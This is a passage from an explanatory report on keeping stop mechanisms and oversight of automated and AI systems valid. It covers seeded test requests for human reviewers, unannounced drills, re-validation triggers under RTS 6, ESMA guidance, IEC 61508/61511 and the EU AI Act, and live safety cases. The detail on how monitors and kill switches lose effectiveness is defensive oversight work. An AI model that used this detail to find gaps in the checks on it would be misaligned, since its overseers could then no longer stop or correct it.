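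To test the reviewer, a company can mix harmless copies of bad requests into the normal queue and automatically block any that the reviewer approves. Airports test screeners in a similar way, using software that adds images of weapons to X-rays of real bags and records whether the screener reports them. The reviewer keeps the usual workload, and the bad cases stay rare, which matters because people are worse at spotting things they seldom see. Ten test requests per working day would give 300 in six weeks. If the reviewers caught all of them, the company could estimate that the miss rate is below about 1%, at least for bad requests similar to those in the test.

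### Unannounced drills

Test requests do not show whether somebody will notice a fault and press "stop". To find out, the company needs to run drills on ordinary days, with the usual phone calls and false alarms. Citigroup's case suggests that the people who cover for holidays should sometimes take part. The organisers should measure the response time from when they introduce the fault, because the alarm may be late. Some drills should involve an unusual but harmless event, to test whether staff stop the system when they should not.

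Aviation provides good evidence for running drills without warning. In 2013, the NASA psychologist Stephen Casner and colleagues put 18 airline pilots in a simulator and gave them emergencies that all pilots practise, such as a stall and an engine failure on take-off. The pilots responded well and consistently when the emergencies came in the familiar way, but their responses were worse and varied widely when the same emergencies came unexpectedly. An announced drill may therefore mostly measure how well people remember the drill.

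Nuclear operators in the United States take a yearly simulator test in which they know something will go wrong, but not what. Even when operators expect a fault, their performance depends heavily on its details. In an international study at a simulator in Halden, Norway, 14 crews had to deal with a burst tube in a steam generator. One crew missed the time limit when the usual signs were present, but seven missed a slightly longer limit when another fault hid some of those signs. A company that drills only with clear alarms might therefore overestimate how well its operators would do when the signs are less clear.

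Unannounced drills carry risks. In January 2018, a worker at Hawaii's emergency agency mistook a surprise drill for a real missile attack and sent a warning to the public, which the agency took 38 minutes to correct. Staff who have had many drills may also mistake a real emergency for a drill. Organisers can reduce both risks by telling staff the month of a drill but not the day, blocking any action during the drill that would affect the public, and agreeing on a phrase that means the emergency is real.

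The drill should continue after the stop, because staff will then have to do the work another way. A hospital that halts its ordering software needs to know how many orders an hour its staff can write by hand and how long they can keep up that pace.

Even a good drill record proves little about rare failures. A year of monthly drills without a miss is consistent with a failure rate as high as 22%. Showing that a person will succeed in 999 of 1,000 cases would take about 3,000 drills without a miss, or nearly 58 years at one a week. If part of a stop must be that reliable, the company has to assign it to equipment it can test thousands of times.

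## When a past test no longer counts

Suppose the payment company has finished its 105,000 trials and the system has passed. The result applies to the conditions during the trials, which include how many payments arrived, how quickly the monitor worked, what else the duty manager had to do, how the connected systems behaved and which software was running. If one of these changes, the stop may still work, but the trials are no longer good evidence that it does.

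### Listing the assumptions

Engineers can find most of a test's assumptions by listing everything in its set-up that stayed the same across trials. Each assumption then needs a measurement and a limit. A measurement that crosses its limit triggers re-validation, which means showing again that the system meets the requirement.

| Assumption | What to measure | Limit |
|---|---|---|
| Load: no more than 200 payments a second arrive | The busiest second of each day | 200 payments |
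| Speed: the monitor finds a fault within 48 seconds | Detection time in drills | 48 seconds |
| Staffing: the duty manager supervises only this system | Systems and alerts per duty manager | A second system, or 12 alerts an hour |
| Connected systems: sales records arrive promptly | Age of the newest record | 5 seconds |
| Software: the gate and monitor are the versions tested | Version numbers, compared at every start | Any difference |

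Crossing a limit sometimes means repeating only part of the test programme. For example, if the duty manager takes on a second system, the company needs new drills but no new trials of the gate.

The company could also treat a missing measurement as a crossed limit. Otherwise, a broken load counter would make an old test appear valid indefinitely. Zabolotnii's contract for AI agents has a similar rule, in which an unknown result on a mandatory condition blocks the action just as a failure does.

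### How long headroom lasts

Headroom is the ratio of the load in the test to the highest load in current use. If the load doubles every D months and the test covered H times today's peak, the test lasts for

D × log₂(H) months

| Load in the test | If load doubles every 12 months | If load doubles every 4 months |
|---|---|---|
| 2 times today's peak | 12 months | 4 months |
| 4 times today's peak | 24 months | 8 months |
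| 8 times today's peak | 36 months | 12 months |

European trading firms have to test once a year at twice their recent peak, which is enough if their load doubles yearly. But suppose a firm's peak starts at 5,000 messages a second and doubles every four months. The firm tests at 10,000, but its peak exceeds that level after four months and reaches 40,000 by the next yearly test. For the eight months before that test, the firm has no evidence that its kill switch works at peak load.

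The trigger also has to leave time for the new test. If the test takes a month to arrange and run, a load that doubles every four months will grow by 19% in the meantime, so the firm has to start arranging the test when the load reaches 84% of the tested level, or about 8,400 messages a second. Sudden growth doesn't leave that time. An AI agent that works ten times as fast as the old software puts the load through more than three doublings on its first day, so the firm has to test before installing it.

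When the load doubles, a new test needs a shorter deadline as well as the higher load. Suppose a company can tolerate 200 faulty payments and set a 2-second limit for stopping the system when it handled 100 payments a second. At 200 a second, a stop that takes 1.2 seconds would still meet that limit but let through 240 faulty payments.

### When trading firms have to test again

The European Commission's trading rules, RTS 6, mostly require new tests when somebody changes something. Under Article 5, a person chosen by senior management must authorise every substantial update, and the firm must run further tests after substantial changes to its trading system or its access to an exchange. It must also record who made and approved each material software change, when, and what the change involved. Article 11 requires a review before any material change to the live trading environment, and a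 deeper review for bigger changes.

Sending more orders through the same software changes neither the software nor the firm's access to the exchange, so it does not necessarily trigger a test under Article 5. The firm might not examine the increase until its yearly validation under Article 9, which covers its algorithms, its governance and its plans for keeping the business running.

ESMA's *Supervisory Briefing on Algorithmic Trading in the EU* (2026), from the EU's financial markets regulator, gives more detail on what counts as a material change. ESMA (2026) describes the briefing as a non-binding tool to make national regulators' supervision more consistent. It defines a material change as any modification that may alter a system's behavior, risk profile or compliance. Firms have to test after each material change, and ESMA considers it good practice to consider a new test after changes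 such as these:

| What changes | Examples |
|---|---|
| Decision rules | How the algorithm chooses price, timing or quantity |
| Execution | Order types, or how the algorithm splits and routes orders |
| Scope | New instruments, exchanges or asset classes |
| Risk controls | Thresholds, kill switch logic or alert triggers |
| External dependencies | New suppliers or data feeds, or changed access arrangements |
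| Adaptive capabilities | Retraining or modifying a machine-learning component |

This list covers both Citigroup's loosened price threshold and the Power Peg counter that Knight moved without a new test.

ESMA also warns that small recalibrations can add up to a material change that nobody has tested. It does not say how much change is too much, so each firm has to set its own limit.

The list has no entry for higher volume or speed alone. ESMA's advice on pre-trade controls comes closer to covering it. ESMA advises firms to test these controls before use, after a major change to the algorithm that contains them, after an incident that casts doubt on them, and after a major change in market conditions that could make them ineffective. It also advises firms to count how often each control triggers. If a firm sends twice as many orders, a control that works as well as before will trigger about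 twice as often. Firms can use the rate per order to help judge whether the limit still suits the orders, and the total to see how often they depend on the control. ESMA does not recommend similar counts for kill switches.

The rest of the briefing mainly covers who controls the limits. Traders should not be able to override a hard block or avoid it by splitting an order, and the limits should apply to the whole order as well as its parts. ESMA recommends that traders have to take an active step, such as re-entering the order, to dismiss a soft block. That would have made it harder for Citigroup's trader to dismiss every soft block at once. A firm that uses another company's algorithm remains responsible for testing it and should be able to suspend it without that company's consent.

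### Changes in process plants

The safety standards IEC 61508 and IEC 61511 rely on impact analysis, in which engineers work out which safety functions a change could affect before they make it. If the change could affect safety, they return to the earliest design stage it affects and redo the work from there. For example, if a plant replaces a six-inch valve with an eight-inch one, the new valve may take eight seconds to close instead of six. The engineers then have to recheck the response time, even though the sensor and logic solver are the same.

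IEC 61508 also treats a change in how a plant is used as a possible reason for an impact analysis, so a decision to run a reactor faster should prompt one. But if the change is gradual, people might not request one. A plant that raises production by 2% a month will produce 27% more after a year, even though each increase looks routine. If the reactor now heats up sooner after a cooling failure, the stop has less time to work than its designers assumed.

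IEC 61511 also requires operators to compare how often they need each safety function with the rate assumed in the original risk assessment. This comparison can reveal a problem even if nobody has changed the equipment, but it works poorly when demands are rare. If a function's demand rate rises from once in ten years to once in five, operators will probably see no more than one demand in the next five years. A trading firm that normally blocks 1,000 orders a day could notice a doubling the next day.

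### Substantial modification under the EU AI Act

Under the EU AI Act, the provider of a high-risk AI system must complete a conformity assessment to show that the system meets the Act's requirements. *Article 3* defines a substantial modification as a later change that the provider did not foresee or plan in that assessment, and that either affects the system's compliance or alters the purpose for which the provider assessed it.

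According to the European Commission's *Article 43*, an online copy of the law that does not include the July 2026 amendments, a substantial modification requires a new assessment. A system that continues to learn does not need one for changes that its provider determined in advance and documented. The Commission's *Recital 128* gives a new operating system or software architecture as examples of changes that may require a new assessment.

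*Evolving AI Systems under the AI Act* (Schnurr, 2026) describes harder cases. An employer might change the scoring weights in its hiring software and lower the score needed for the shortlist, which could change the risks without any new code or training data. In another example, a hospital uses one AI system to estimate patients' risk before surgery, and a second system uses that estimate to decide how readily to raise an alarm on the ward. An update that makes the first system more accurate for elderly patients could make the alarms less reliable, even though nobody has changed the alarm system.

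Suppose the hiring software goes from 100 applicants a day to 10,000, with the same code, settings and purpose. A recruiter who used to review every decision can now review only 1% of them, so human oversight is much weaker. The increase in volume probably does not count as a substantial modification, because nobody has changed the system.

The provider could make the problem easier to detect by stating a maximum load in its instructions. If the instructions allow 200 applicants a day for each recruiter, an employer with one recruiter and 10,000 applicants is clearly outside them. Under Article 3, a system's intended purpose includes the conditions of use in those instructions, so a regulator might argue that the intended purpose has changed. The employer could reply that the system itself has not.

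This question may not arise for older systems. Mondaq's *EU AI Act News* (2026) reports that the Act's rules will apply to operators of high-risk systems already in service only if the design changes significantly after the new start dates. A private employer could therefore install hiring software before December 2027 and later use it for a hundred times as many applicants without having to meet the high-risk requirements.

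| Rules | What leads to a new test or assessment | What happens if only speed or volume rises |
|---|---|---|
| RTS 6 | A substantial change, or the yearly validation | The firm may not test at the higher load for up to a year |
| ESMA's briefing | A material change; for pre-trade controls, also an incident or a major market change | Trigger counts may reveal the growth |
| IEC 61508 and 61511 | A change to the safety system, the plant or its use | Demand counts may reveal it, but gradual growth can go unnoticed |
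| EU AI Act | A substantial modification | Probably nothing, unless the provider has stated a limit |

### Choosing what to test again

An impact analysis can keep re-testing manageable. At the payment company, engineers would trace the stop from the button to the gate and the monitor, and check whether a change affects any part's speed, capacity or failure behavior. Suppose the company adds a fraud check that takes the gate 5 milliseconds per payment. If the gate handles payments one at a time and used to need 6 milliseconds for each, its capacity falls from 167 payments a second to 91. It can no longer keep up with 100 a second, so the company has to repeat the load tests even though it has not changed the stop.

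A new AI model's behavior should also be compared with the old model's. A report by the JRC, the European Commission's research service, discusses two ways to measure how much a modified general-purpose model has changed. One compares the two versions' abilities or individual answers, and the other uses indirect measures related to the modification. Comparing answers would show whether a new model approves different payments, but not whether it gives the same answers ten times as fast.

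Regression tests come next, repeating a fixed set of stop tests after every change. The engineers should compare the results with the last full test as well as the previous version. Suppose a stop takes 1 second and each new version makes it 3% slower. A rule that flags a 5% slowdown from one version to the next would never trigger, yet after 24 versions the stop would take just over 2 seconds and miss its deadline. A rule that flags a 20% slowdown since the last full test would trigger at the seventh version. Comparing results with the last full test is one way to apply ESMA's warning about small changes.

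The company can then release the new version in stages, starting with a small share of the work. Article 8 of RTS 6 requires trading firms to set limits beforehand on the instruments an algorithm trades, the price, value and number of its orders, the positions it builds up and the number of exchanges it uses. The limits are also meant for algorithms that have already worked on another exchange. The payment company could start at 10 payments a second and move to 25, 50 and 100, triggering the stop several times at each stage. Otherwise, the release could go smoothly without ever running the stop code, much as Google's regional rollout never ran its faulty quota check.

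After the release, engineers can compare logged stop times with the deadline. Suppose three quarterly drills at peak load take 0.8, 1.0 and 1.25 seconds. All meet the 2-second deadline, but the time grows by 25% each quarter. At that pace, the stop will take 1.95 seconds in six months and 2.44 seconds in nine, so the engineers should investigate now. The log has to include the load at each stop so that they can compare stops made under similar loads.

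Real stops and drills are rare, so the company can also send a test command along the same route every minute. The gate would record its arrival without stopping payments, which would give 1,440 measurements a day. These would show the command's delay but not how long payments take to stop.

### Safety cases that use live data

A safety case is a written argument, supported by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a particular use. UL 4600, an American safety standard for self-driving vehicles and other autonomous products, connects this argument to measurements called safety performance indicators. Each indicator has a threshold, and crossing it means that a claim in the argument no longer holds.

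The payment company might claim in its safety case that duty managers respond to an alert within 20 seconds in 95% of drills. If the figure falls to 85%, engineers mark the claim as unsupported and identify every other claim that depends on it, such as the claim that staff can stop a fault before the 60-second hold ends. They must then correct the problem, test again or restrict the system.

Zabolotnii notes that "dynamic assurance cases", which update their evidence while a system runs, already exist. In Zabolotnii's own contract, the evidence determines whether an agent may take each action. That matters for a fast system because, if people reviewed its safety case only once a month, it could keep running for weeks after an indicator crossed its threshold. But live indicators cannot reveal a problem that nobody measures, and they are slow to confirm claims about very rare failures.

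### Is constant re-validation affordable?

Repeating every test after every change would be impractical for many companies. The payment company's full programme takes about a week on ten copies of the system, so the company could run it three times a year, but not after every release if it releases software daily.

Frequent reviews can also become routine paperwork. ESMA wants firms to state in their yearly self-assessment whether they comply with each article of RTS 6. A firm could do much of this by copying last year's answers. Staff who have to approve dozens of changes a day may stop reading them, as reviewers of AI agents' requests do.

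Schnurr warns that too broad a definition of substantial modification could discourage providers from improving their systems. A provider might, for example, delay a useful correction to avoid another assessment. Schnurr suggests that the EU could leave routine updates alone but check periodically whether they add up to a substantial modification, and acknowledges that these checks would also be a burden. The paper belongs to a series that received support or input from companies including Apple and Microsoft, which have an interest in lighter rules, but the disincentive it describes is real. As of June 2026, the Commission had not issued its guidelines on substantial modification.

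Automation can reduce the cost of retesting. The payment company could run a few hundred stop tests overnight after each release, and run the full programme only when the impact analysis identifies a change as serious or a limit is crossed.

The company can also cap the system's speed at the last level it tested. If demand exceeds the cap, the system delays or refuses the excess. Nobody should be able to raise the cap without a test result for the new level, so managers can weigh the cost of a new test against the extra business. The payment software should not be able to change the cap.

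Even with a speed cap, the company still has to monitor the other assumptions, because it may cut staff, retrain the model or connect a slower database while the payment rate stays the same. A cap is also a poor choice where work cannot wait, as in a hospital or a ship's missile defence, so operators of such systems have to test well ahead of demand.
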